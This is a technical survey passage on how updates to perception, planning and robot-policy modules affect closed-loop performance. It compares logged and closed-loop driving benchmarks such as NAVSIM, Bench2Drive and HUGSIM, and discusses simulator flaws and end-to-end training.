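The engineers who tuned the planner know where the old detector's 100 errors occur, say under bridges and in low sun, and they made the planner slow down there. The new detector makes 70 errors. Slowing down protects the car against the 30 that the old detector also makes, but not against the other 40, which occur where the planner drives at full speed.

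Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, took an idea from research on people who rely on a model's advice and applied it to software pipelines. They recommend reporting two scores along with accuracy. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, here 860 of 900, or 96 percent. The other is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, here 30 of 70, or 43 percent. Most of the new model's errors are therefore ones the old model did not make.

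Even retraining on identical data can produce a model that fails on cases the old one got right. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-scoring models that differed only in their random seed. Both models were right about 70.5 percent of the time, but the second was right on only 94.5 percent of the cases the first got right, a loss of about 39 cases per 1,000. Another score they report implies a loss of 64 per 1,000, and the two figures cannot both be correct at that accuracy. A loss of either size would be a noticeable change for a planner tuned to the first model.

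They also simulated a pipeline in which a model reads the characters on receipts and a hand-written filter looks for fake company names such as "Nlke". The updated model learned from five times as much data, but a quarter of the labels for some easily confused characters were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77 percent, while accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89 to 10 percent. They calculated from the single-character accuracies that the system would misread "Nlke" 86 percent of the time instead of 55. The effect is one-way because the choice of model doesn't change the receipts.

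### Why retraining the neighbor may not help

Engineers can adapt the downstream model to the new upstream one, but this did not prevent the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues describe. They trace such cases to three possible causes:

- The new upstream output lacks information that the downstream model needs.
- The information is there, but the downstream model is too simple to use it, for example because it can only separate classes with a straight line.
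- The downstream model could use the information but has too few training examples to learn how.

Retraining downstream modules cannot remove the first cause. Suppose a camera detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians and a lidar detector misses 60 different ones. A fusion module that accepts a detection from either misses none. Engineers then retrain the camera detector on labels generated by the lidar detector, and it now misses the same 60 pedestrians as the lidar detector. The camera detector's misses fall from 100 to 60, but the fused system's misses rise from 0 to 60.

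Wu and colleagues measured their cases in a system that estimates distance with two cameras. A network estimates disparity, the distance an object shifts between the left and right images, and the system divides a constant by the disparity to get the object's distance. If the constant is 400, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 50 m away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating both disparities by one pixel places the near object at 10.3 m and the far one at 57 m.

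The old network was trained to minimize errors in distance, which emphasizes far objects. The new one was trained to minimize errors in disparity, which the test also measured. The new network's average test error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one. Its error was lower within 20 m but higher beyond that, at about 1.2 compared with 1.1. Wu and colleagues then retrained two types of object detector on the output of each network. The table shows the detectors' average precision, where higher is better.

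| Retrained detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on those within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on those within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 |

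Most cars in the data are far away, which explains the loss for cars, although a one-point difference could also come from randomness in training. The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test counts only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new network is better. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to distant pedestrians in the training set, whose shapes had become noisier. When they removed those pedestrians, the new network did better than the old one. But Point-RCNN only returned to about its score before the update (34.2 compared with 34.4), so it gained nothing from the better network.

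### Better detection, worse driving decisions

The effect of a detection error on driving also depends on how the planner responds to it. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran one detector on low- and high-resolution images and sent the detected objects to a braking controller. The higher resolution changed the controller's braking score in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 47 percent of those. In 76 percent of the worsened frames from a smaller set of scenes, the controller reacted to a false object that the detector had reported at high resolution.

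Replacing a detector with one of nearly equal quality worsened decisions in 45 to 52 percent of affected frames. Three clear upgrades still worsened decisions in 41 to 44 percent of the frames they affected.

These scores are for single frames in a fixed scene, so they too describe a one-way pipeline. Pham Cong and Luong tested whether such scores predict what happens as the car keeps driving. In 70 simulated cases where the choice of detector changed the planner's safety score over 8 seconds, the single-frame score correctly predicted the direction of the change 57 percent of the time. The confidence interval is 40 to 73 percent, so the single-frame score may be no better than chance.

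Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested detector updates in 16-second closed-loop simulations. They adapted three published detectors to a new car's cameras and ran each version with a rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) and with a learned one (Diffusion Planner). Detection quality is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the share of events the car completed successfully.

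| Detector | Detection quality | Success, PDM-Closed | Success, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
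| True object positions | not applicable | 89.7% | 56.8% |

Better detection helped in five of the six comparisons and made almost no difference in the sixth. But the learned planner did worse with true object positions than with any of the adapted detectors, much as perfect forecasts failed to help the planners in the previous section. The two planners received the same objects, so the effect of a detector update depends on the planner. The simulations do not separate the direct effect of the different detections from the effect of the car reaching different places.

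### An error that the planner repeats

The same study shows a clear closed-loop effect. Zhu and colleagues retrained a planner on recordings from the new car, then trained it further with a reward for the quality of each complete planned path. The second step raised the score on recorded data from 0.784 to 0.809 but lowered the closed-loop success rate from 84.4 to 78.1 percent, below the 82.2 percent before any retraining.

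The first part of each plan was faster than the car's current speed, by 0.18 m/s in the original planner and 0.70 m/s after both steps. The reward barely penalized this error. Making the first part of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster changed the paths' scores by less than 0.001. But the error can accumulate, because the car follows only the first half second of a plan before making a new one, which starts from the speed the car has just reached. If nothing else corrected the error, seven plans in 4 seconds would add about 5 m/s.

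Zhu and colleagues fixed this by training the planner on recorded images while setting its speed input to the speed that resulted from its own previous plan. The extra speed disappeared, and the success rate rose to 95.2 percent. The test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner failed on them. The other road users followed their recorded motion.

Negative flips can also outnumber positive ones over a series of updates. In the ContinualDrive benchmark, Li and colleagues compared each planner's first and last versions on 56 closed-loop scenarios in each of 12 runs. When the other cars followed their recorded trajectories, PlanTF went from pass to fail 146 times and from fail to pass 56 times. For Diffusion Planner, the counts were 107 and 23.

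### Swapping one skill in a robot

Replacing a module has a more direct physical effect when modules take turns moving a robot, because each one starts where the last one stopped. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole, using separate networks for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. They trained four versions of each network, differing only in random seed, and replaced one network at a time. They ran every combination from the same 100 starting states, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results.

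The table shows success rates for the reaching network. Each row except the last is for a robot whose other three networks come from one version. The last row shows how often each reaching network completed the whole task by itself.

| Other three networks | Reaching 1 | Reaching 2 | Reaching 3 | Reaching 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 16% | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| Version 2 | 29% | 19% | 48% | 74% |
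| Version 3 | 8% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| Version 4 | 17% | 12% | 40% | 71% |
| None | 5% | 3% | 27% | 88% |

Qin and colleagues call this a dominant-skill effect, because one network largely determines whether the system succeeds. Installing reaching network 4 raises the success rate by 46 to 55 points, and removing it lowers the rate by 31 to 59 points. These gains and losses cancel when averaged over all the swaps, so the average hides how much replacing the reaching network can matter.

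Network 4's final states were about 30 percent less spread out than those of the other reaching networks. This did not support the explanation that a strong reaching network ends in a wider range of positions, so that the next network always finds something familiar. Network 4's movements were neither the smoothest nor the shortest, and its actions were not the most unusual. However, the researchers compared the final states of the reaching networks only with one another, not with the states in which the grasping networks had trained. The test therefore rules out a wider range of final positions as the explanation, but not a mismatch between neighboring networks.

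A simpler explanation is that network 4 can do the whole task and may have nearly finished it before handing over. Network 4 did better alone (88 percent) than in the robots that combined it with other networks through a single swap (55 to 83 percent), which would fit this explanation.

Qin and colleagues also blended the weights of network 4 with those of each weaker network in small steps. The blended networks' success rates when tested alone and in the full system had a correlation of 0.94. In a door-opening task, a strong grasping network raised one failing robot's success rate from 0 to 83 percent. A strong placing network left the same robot at 0 percent, because the attempt failed before the placing phase. A module's performance alone is therefore informative about the full system only if the robot reaches the stage where the module is needed.

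### Compressing a robot policy

Engineers also replace a module when they compress it to fit on a robot's computer. In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) compressed networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They stored each weight in 2 bits instead of 16, which introduces rounding errors. Compression software usually places these errors where they least affect the network's output on calibration data, in this case human demonstrations.

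Suppose part of the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every demonstration. The software can round w₂ from 0.6 to 0 without any measured loss. Other rounding errors make the robot move slightly differently, and it reaches a state where x₂ is 0.5. The output is now wrong by 0.3, which pushes the robot further from the demonstrations.

The right calibration data would come from the states that the compressed policy visits, but those depend on how the software compressed it. Chen and colleagues express this as a fixed point:

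H* = average of x·xᵀ over the states visited by the policy compressed with H*

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer, and H records how large those inputs are and which ones occur together. Compressing with the fixed point H* produces a policy whose own runs give H* again. This property is the compression counterpart of performative stability.

Chen and colleagues carry out one round of this:

1. Compress the policy using demonstrations.
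2. Run the compressed policy 256 times from varied starting states and record one state from the early part of each run.
3. Add these states to the demonstrations, along with copies of the demonstration images with altered lighting and cropping.
4. Compress the original policy again with the enlarged dataset.

The table shows success rates for the robot model GR00T N1.7 on 1,000 simulated tasks with changed camera angles or starting positions. The uncompressed model reached 61.8 percent.

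| Added to the demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% |
| States from the policy's own runs | 54.8% |
| Altered lighting and cropping | 55.4% |
| Both | 57.5% |
| Both, after a second round | 56.7% |

Adding the policy's own states raised the success rate only when the altered images were added too, and lowered it otherwise. A success rate measured on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences are hard to distinguish from chance, although running every version on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. For a second model, π0.5, the full procedure raised the success rate from 72.6 to 73.4 percent. The gain was larger with coarser rounding, from 65.6 to 73.9 percent at 1 bit per weight on the standard version of the benchmark.

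Measurements inside GR00T N1.7 support the proposed mechanism more clearly. Recalibration reduced the error on the compressed policy's own states in 427 of 432 layers but slightly increased errors on demonstrations. The older calibration would therefore have looked better in a test on demonstrations alone. Much of the final performance came from a separate step that used only demonstration data to fine-tune the compressed model to match the original's internal signals. This step raised GR00T N1.7 from 57.5 to 60.4 percent.

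### Rerun everything, or choose

Rerunning the whole loop after every change is safest, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four phases with four network versions each give 256 combinations, whereas testing the 16 networks separately takes 16 sets of runs. In ordinary software, engineers reduce the work by rerunning only the tests that depend on a changed file. Qin and colleagues found that this rule fails for retrained networks. Checking the training code selected no tests because the code had not changed, while checking the weights file selected all of them because the weights changed with every update.

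The researchers instead compared how often the old and new networks each completed the task alone. If the rates differed by at least 10 points, they relied on this comparison. Otherwise, they reran the full system. Of the 48 updates they tested, 24 did not improve the system. Full reruns, which ignored drops of less than 5 points, caught 12 of these. Comparing single networks caught 13 without any full reruns, and the combined method caught 15 with half the reruns. The three additional updates that the combined method caught compared with full reruns were drops too small for a full rerun to flag, and the advantage could be due to chance. The result comes from one task, and the researchers used the same 100 starting states both to make the decisions and to judge them.

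The method is harder to apply to a car, because a detector cannot drive by itself. Engineers could pair each new detector with a fixed reference planner, but the results with PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner show that another planner may respond differently. Predicting which cases will break is also unreliable, at least for language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals that take little compute, such as the old model's confidence and how much the update changed its output, and found none that works in general.

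*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) tests a way to limit retraining after a perception update in an end-to-end network. The driving policy stays frozen, and a small added layer converts the new perception output into the old format. This layer cannot restore information that the new output lacks, and any remaining difference can lead the car to new places, so engineers would still need to run the system in closed loop again.

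For a selected pairing, engineers can separate one-way effects from feedback effects by running the old and new systems in two tests. Replaying the same recorded inputs through both systems shows the one-way effects. Letting both drive from the same starting states adds the effects of feedback. Changing only one module at a time makes the cause clear. This matters because a forecaster and planner retrained together could each have a perfect fit while the system diverged.

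Engineers should count newly failed and newly fixed scenarios separately, and they need enough runs to find rare failures. If an update breaks 1 in 100 scenarios, they need about 300 runs on randomly chosen scenarios for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the broken ones. Each software update to a fleet requires a new set of runs.

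## Benchmark comparisons of logged and closed-loop driving scores

Rerunning a whole driving system after every update is slow, so researchers mostly compare driving models on recordings. Several public benchmarks add part of the feedback that recordings lack. The table lists the main ones, starting with those where the model's own actions matter least.

| Benchmark | Images the model receives | Does the plan change later images? | Other cars |
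|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, displacement error | Recorded | No | Recorded |
| NAVSIM | Recorded, at one moment | No | Replay their recorded motion |
| NAVSIM, second version | Recorded, then rendered in advance | No, but it decides which images count most | Follow a simple rule |
| Bench2Drive | Game-engine graphics | Yes | React to the car |
| HUGSIM | Rendered from reconstructed real scenes | Yes | Replayed or scripted |

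### Distance from the human's path

nuScenes is a public dataset of recorded drives. Models plan a path for the next few seconds, and the score is the average distance from the path the human took, called displacement error. The car never carries out the plan.

Suppose the human driver passed a parked car with 0.6 m to spare. A plan that runs 0.7 m closer would hit the car, but its error relative to the human's path is only 0.7 m, less than half the error of a safe plan that stays 1.5 m further away. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites a comparison of 45 models in which good scores on recordings did not reliably mean good driving.

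Models can score well on nuScenes without camera images. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75 percent of the scenarios are simple straight driving, and most planners also receive a direction command derived from where the human driver ended up. AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's motion but no images, matched the best displacement errors of its time. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) confirmed that the car's speed and acceleration are enough for a top score.

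In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a version of AD-MLP drive in reconstructed nuScenes scenes. It completed 13.4 percent of the route on average and scored 6.5 out of 100, while three published camera models scored between 19.4 and 46.7. It still had the best collision subscore of all the models tested, probably because it did not drive far enough to encounter much traffic.

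Logged error is more informative about closed-loop driving when the scenes are more varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers a wider range of driving behavior, AD-MLP had both the highest displacement error and the worst closed-loop driving.

nuPlan, the log-based simulator from the earlier planning experiments, allowed a direct comparison because it scores the same planner both ways. Dauner and colleagues (2023) found that displacement errors did not predict closed-loop driving there. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount, the planner ranked first on logs in the 2023 nuPlan challenge did poorly in closed loop. Learned planners tended to do well on logs, while rule-based planners did well when they had to drive.

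### One plan, with no feedback

NAVSIM keeps the recorded images but replaces the distance from the human's path with simulated consequences. The model sees one moment and plans 4 seconds ahead. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while other road users repeat their recorded motion. The score combines five subscores between 0 and 1:

score = collisions × staying on the road × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort)/12

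An at-fault collision with another road user or leaving the road reduces the score to zero. But a waiting car that stays where it is gets full marks for everything except progress, so it scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100.

The developers removed easy scenes, where keeping a constant speed and heading scored above 80, and scenes where the human scored below 80. This lowered the constant-speed baseline from 79 to 22. On the remaining test scenes, a network without cameras scored 65.6, the sensor-based models scored 83 to 84, and the human driver scored 94.8.

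The developers tested the score on 151 planners in nuPlan. For each of the five planner types, the new score agreed with closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 to 4 seconds, but changed little when the other cars reacted by a simple rule instead of replaying recordings. In these tests, the disagreement therefore came mainly from what happens to the car after its first plan, and less from other drivers' reactions.

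### Views rendered in advance

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to NAVSIM to test recovery from small deviations. They reconstructed each scene in 3D and rendered images from positions around where the human driver was after 4 seconds, up to 2 m to either side and every 5 m along the road. The model plans again from each position, and positions close to the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

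The rendered positions are the same for every model, so no model receives a view produced by its own driving. A model whose first plan ends 3 m to the side is judged from positions no more than 2 m out. The procedure also stops after the second plan, whereas an 8-second closed-loop run in nuPlan has 80 plans.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the single-stage score. These planners received the true positions of objects instead of images, so the comparison does not validate the rendered views.

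Scores labeled NAVSIM v2 may come from different tests. The model DrivoR scored 54.5 on the official two-stage leaderboard in March 2026, but 90.1 in a later paper's table of v2 scores. Applying the new formula to the old test scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage, would explain the difference.

### Letting the model drive

Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, so each of the model's actions changes the next image it receives. The model drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but does both scores 42 out of 100. The benchmark's weakness is realism, because a game engine renders the images and a program controls the traffic.

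HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey instead reconstruct scenes from real driving data and render the view from wherever the model has driven the car. Their images look more like real roads, but the renderer has to fill in more missing detail as the car moves further from the recorded path.

### Eight models on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight models that researchers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

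| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Among the subscores, progress has the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and collision avoidance has the lowest (0.45). The collision correlation is low partly because all eight models score above 97 on that subscore. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven models, although the values in their table give about −0.14, and both are too weak to be useful.

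Much of the 0.90 rank correlation comes from the three weakest models, which rank last on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The three models with the highest NAVSIM scores are within 2 points of each other, but their driving scores range from 66.8 to 89.2.

SafeDrive drops the most, from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalizes. But SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two models that overtook it, and this comparison uses a version of the driving score that leaves out the penalty for driving too slowly. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of one model can differ by about 5 points. That could explain why the top two models swap places, but it less easily explains why SafeDrive scored 7 and 9 points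 below the models that overtook it.

Waymo's scaling study (Baniodeh and colleagues, 2025) found a closer relationship between error on logs and failures in closed loop. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the two follow a power law within one family of models as developers add training data and compute, but the relationship does not hold between different architectures. It probably holds within a family because extra data and compute improve a model in many situations at once, including those just off the recorded paths.

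However, logged and closed-loop scores can disagree even between planners that share an architecture. In the ContinualDrive tests described earlier, one planner fine-tuned on new logs often had a lower logged error but always drove worse in closed loop. *BridgeSim*, a project on the gap between the two kinds of score, likewise reports that better logged accuracy can bring diminishing or negative returns in closed loop.

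### Models that cannot turn

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on a basic maneuver, turning at a junction, using 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. The table shows the percentage of turns each model passed.

| Model | NAVSIM score, new formula | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
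| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| UniAD | none | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| Replay of the human | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

On NAVSIM's turning scenes, 86 to 95 percent of the plans from the four scored models succeeded, under a stricter success rule than the simulators used. In closed loop, the six models passed 36 percent of the turns on average. Of the four scored models, garage had the lowest score but passed the most turns on average. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

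To find the cause, Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight starts with slightly different positions, headings or speeds. For most models, 23 to 41 percent of the turns had both passing and failing runs. The failing runs looked much like the passing ones until the car entered the junction, where a small heading error grew instead of shrinking.

They then deliberately introduced such errors in turns that a model had passed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA 14 of 44, and the researchers' own model 5 of 27. Only one direction of rotation caused failures, and that direction depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs. These sizes are realistic because following a wrong plan for half a second turned the car by 3 to 6 degrees and moved it by at most 10 cm.

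In failed turns, the researchers rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. This rescued 7 of 10 turns for garage, 9 of 19 for their own model and 20 of 42 for three models on Odyssey. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3 of the 71 turns. No car could use the heading correction, because it requires knowing the human's path, but it shows that the missing steering was small.

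Logged tests rarely include such heading errors. When garage planned from positions the human had reached, its plan strayed more than 1 m from the human path in 2 to 3 percent of the images inside a junction. When garage drove itself, this rose to 12 percent. Part of the increase is automatic, because the plan starts at the car's position, which may already be off the path.

### Different images or a different task

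In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between logged and closed-loop scores into observation shift and objective mismatch. Observation shift means the test images look different from the training images, for example game graphics instead of photographs. Objective mismatch means the model learned to match a complete recorded path, but in closed-loop driving the car follows only the start of each plan, then replans from its new position while other road users react.

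Changing only the images made the planned paths much worse, but a learned correction of the network's internal signals largely restored their quality. The gap caused by objective mismatch widened once the simulation ran longer than the planning horizon, and the correlation between logged and closed-loop scores fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues conclude that objective mismatch is the main cause.

Their terms are easy to misread because closed-loop distribution shift counts as objective mismatch even though it changes what the model observes. Their measure compares two planners that differ in training objective, training states and replanning frequency, so it cannot separate the effects of these differences.

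Other experiments agree that the look of the images matters less than the car's position, at least with good rendering. Lin and colleagues found that three models had nearly the same logged error on real and reconstructed images, while UniAD's error grew much larger when it drove itself. Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based planner trained only on real images:

| Images | Quality of scene recognition | Planning score |
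|---|---|---|
| Real, human's position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, human's position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, shifted positions 4 seconds later | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering lowered recognition scores but hardly affected planning scores, while the shifted positions lowered planning scores by 17 points. Some of that loss may come from harder traffic 4 seconds later rather than from the shift in position.

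The controller can add to the gap. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that a plan with a low displacement error can contain points, usually in the middle of the path, that are physically inconsistent and hard for a controller to follow.

### Flaws in the simulators

Closed-loop scores depend on the software that connects the model to the simulator. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller ignores the model's path and steers towards the next point on the route if this requires a smaller steering angle or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the model in more than half of all frames, so the model did not have to recover from its own errors.

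The researchers turned this off for two models on a set of 10 routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and the number of routes it completed without a violation fell from three to none. VAD's score was almost unchanged, at 52.4 and 52.5. A baseline that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 48.6, close to either model's score under the default settings.

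The benchmark also gave the models unfamiliar navigation inputs. In the training data, the next route point was typically 4.9 m ahead, but UniAD received points typically 64.6 m ahead during testing. Moving the points closer raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3.

With both problems corrected, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2 across all 220 routes. Earlier published results had UniAD ahead, at 45.8 to VAD's 42.4. UniAD was already last among Wang and colleagues' eight models, so its correction would not change the rank correlation they reported. Of the other seven, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues checked only SparseDriveV2, which does not use the default controller.

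Bench2Drive's comfort score has a more basic flaw. It counts the comfortable one-second segments of each drive, so a stuck car keeps accumulating comfortable seconds. Errors in units and sampling rate also made most normal driving count as uncomfortable. Across eight models, the comfort score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent standing still. Scoring comfort per stretch of road instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

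HUGSIM's overall score mostly measures reactions to scripted traffic, so it does not show the turning failures. The replay of the human driver scored 0.88 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a replay cannot react to them. Garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46, although Garage passed 51 percent of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68 percent.

Results also differ between simulators. The ranking of the six models on AlpaSim's turns is almost the reverse of their ranking on HUGSIM's, though the HUGSIM differences are mostly too small to be certain. The five models, including the researchers' own, that were developed or previously tested on one of the simulators passed 64 percent of the turns there and 36 percent on the other two. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own model passed half as many turns, so a turning score depends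 partly on the controller.

### What a logged score can certify

A good NAVSIM score is evidence that a model usually plans a safe path for the next 4 seconds from positions that human drivers reach. It does not establish that the model can correct its own errors. The score can still serve as a coarse filter, since all three of Wang and colleagues' models with NAVSIM scores below 88.5 had driving scores under 62, and all five models above 88.5 had higher driving scores. Small differences in NAVSIM score mean little, because training the same network from three random seeds changed its score by about a point.

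A good score on one set of roads may not carry over to another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six released models' rankings on nuScenes or NAVSIM with their behavior near pedestrians at a new site. The rank correlation was at most 0.43 in absolute value.

A closed-loop score includes the model's recovery from its own errors, but only under the simulator's controller, images and traffic. There is still little evidence that simulators match real roads. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that its simulator ranks driving policies in the same order as another simulator based on reconstructed scenes. However, two simulators could agree because they share a flaw, such as simulated drivers that give way too easily. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with performance on real roads.

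## Training experiments with end-to-end driving networks

Most models in the benchmark comparisons were end-to-end networks, and many failed once they were driving. Joint training can remove the mismatch between neighboring modules, but it does not change where the training images come from. If those images show human driving, the network can steer into views it never trained on.

### One gradient through both modules

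Engineers who build separate modules train the detector to report true positions and then tune the planner to the detector's output. In an end-to-end network, training computes the gradient of the error in the final plan, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change that error. The gradient passes back through the planner into perception, so both parts change together and the planner trains on the perception features it will receive in use.

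In the lane car example, suppose the detector outputs a·e for a true offset e, so the car corrects by k·a·e per step, and the human driver corrects by 0.8e. At k = 0.5, the update from the old detector (a = 1.6) to the exact one (a = 1) reduced k·a from 0.8 to 0.5. Joint training would instead adjust both a and k to reduce (k·a − 0.8)². Starting from a = 1 and k = 0.5, small gradient steps lead to a ≈ 1.12 and k ≈ 0.71, which brings the product back to 0.8.

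The detector now overstates every offset by 12 percent. Joint training has compensated for this, and the steering error does not reveal it because every pair of gains with a product of 0.8 steers equally well. At an offset of 0.5 m the detector outputs 0.56 m, which would violate a contract that allowed errors of up to 5 cm, even though the car holds its lane.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list less reliance on hand-designed interfaces among the advantages of end-to-end models. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, measured the effect of one such interface on a learned policy that reads a map and the true positions of other vehicles. The policy drove 1.75 km per infraction when its steering and acceleration commands went straight to the simulated car, but 0.78 km when the researchers converted its motion into planned positions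 for a tracking controller to follow.

Most end-to-end networks still have that last interface, because they output a path and leave the steering to a controller. VaVAM, a network in the same study, does not receive the car's speed and trained mostly on slow city driving. On highways it planned to drive slower than the car was already moving. The controller limited braking but not sideways acceleration, so it swerved when the plan required more braking than was possible. Limiting the two together raised the network's driving score from 37.1 to 50.6 out of 100 without retraining.

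In *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, Kim and Kong (2026) kept the controller unchanged and trained the network on additional, smoothed versions of the expert's paths. On 100 short simulated routes, the driving score rose by 28 percent and collisions per kilometer fell by 62 percent.

Many developers keep some internal outputs that engineers can read. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places TransFuser, UniAD and LAV close to hybrids because they train with extra losses on intermediate perception results. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such outputs as a safety gate. Its network scores 8,192 candidate paths and also predicts objects and drivable road. The gate demotes any path that leaves the predicted road or touches a predicted object within the first second. Engineers can state and test a requirement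 for this gate, but it uses the same internal features as the planner, so both will miss an object that is absent from those features. The gate also has no predictions for objects behind the car.

### Looking for a forecast inside the network

Where a network has no readable forecast, researchers can try to recover one. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* did this for three models, one trained by behavior cloning, one by reinforcement learning and one that forecasts several vehicles at once. They take lists of vehicle positions and road lines instead of camera images. The experiment had four steps:

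1. Freeze the model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from an early layer which of 64 squares another vehicle will occupy 1 to 4 seconds later.
2. Train a second probe to read the ego vehicle's own future position from a later layer.
3. Shift the early signal for one vehicle in the direction that the first probe associates with a different square.
4. Check whether the second probe's reading of the ego vehicle's plan changes.

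In most cases the researchers moved the other vehicle's forecast into the ego vehicle's path. In 34 of the 181 cases they corrected an incorrect forecast. The planning readout changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases. These models therefore contain something like an interface between prediction and planning, although no engineer specified it.

The changes occurred in a readout, and no simulated car drove the altered plans. The readout is also coarse, because each square in the paper's maps is 12.5 m wide, more than three lanes. A swerve within one square would count as no change.

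The signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it. The models also left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, even though this should have made driving easier. Scenes with a single car are rare in the training data, and the effect shrank as the researchers added more data. A team with a separate forecaster could have measured late forecasts directly, without first training a probe.

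### What more recordings cannot add

The jointly trained lane car would still fail in a stronger wind. Its recordings end at 0.5 m. If its correction stays at 0.4 m beyond that point, it would drift out of its lane in a wind of 0.45 m per step, just as the car with separate modules did.

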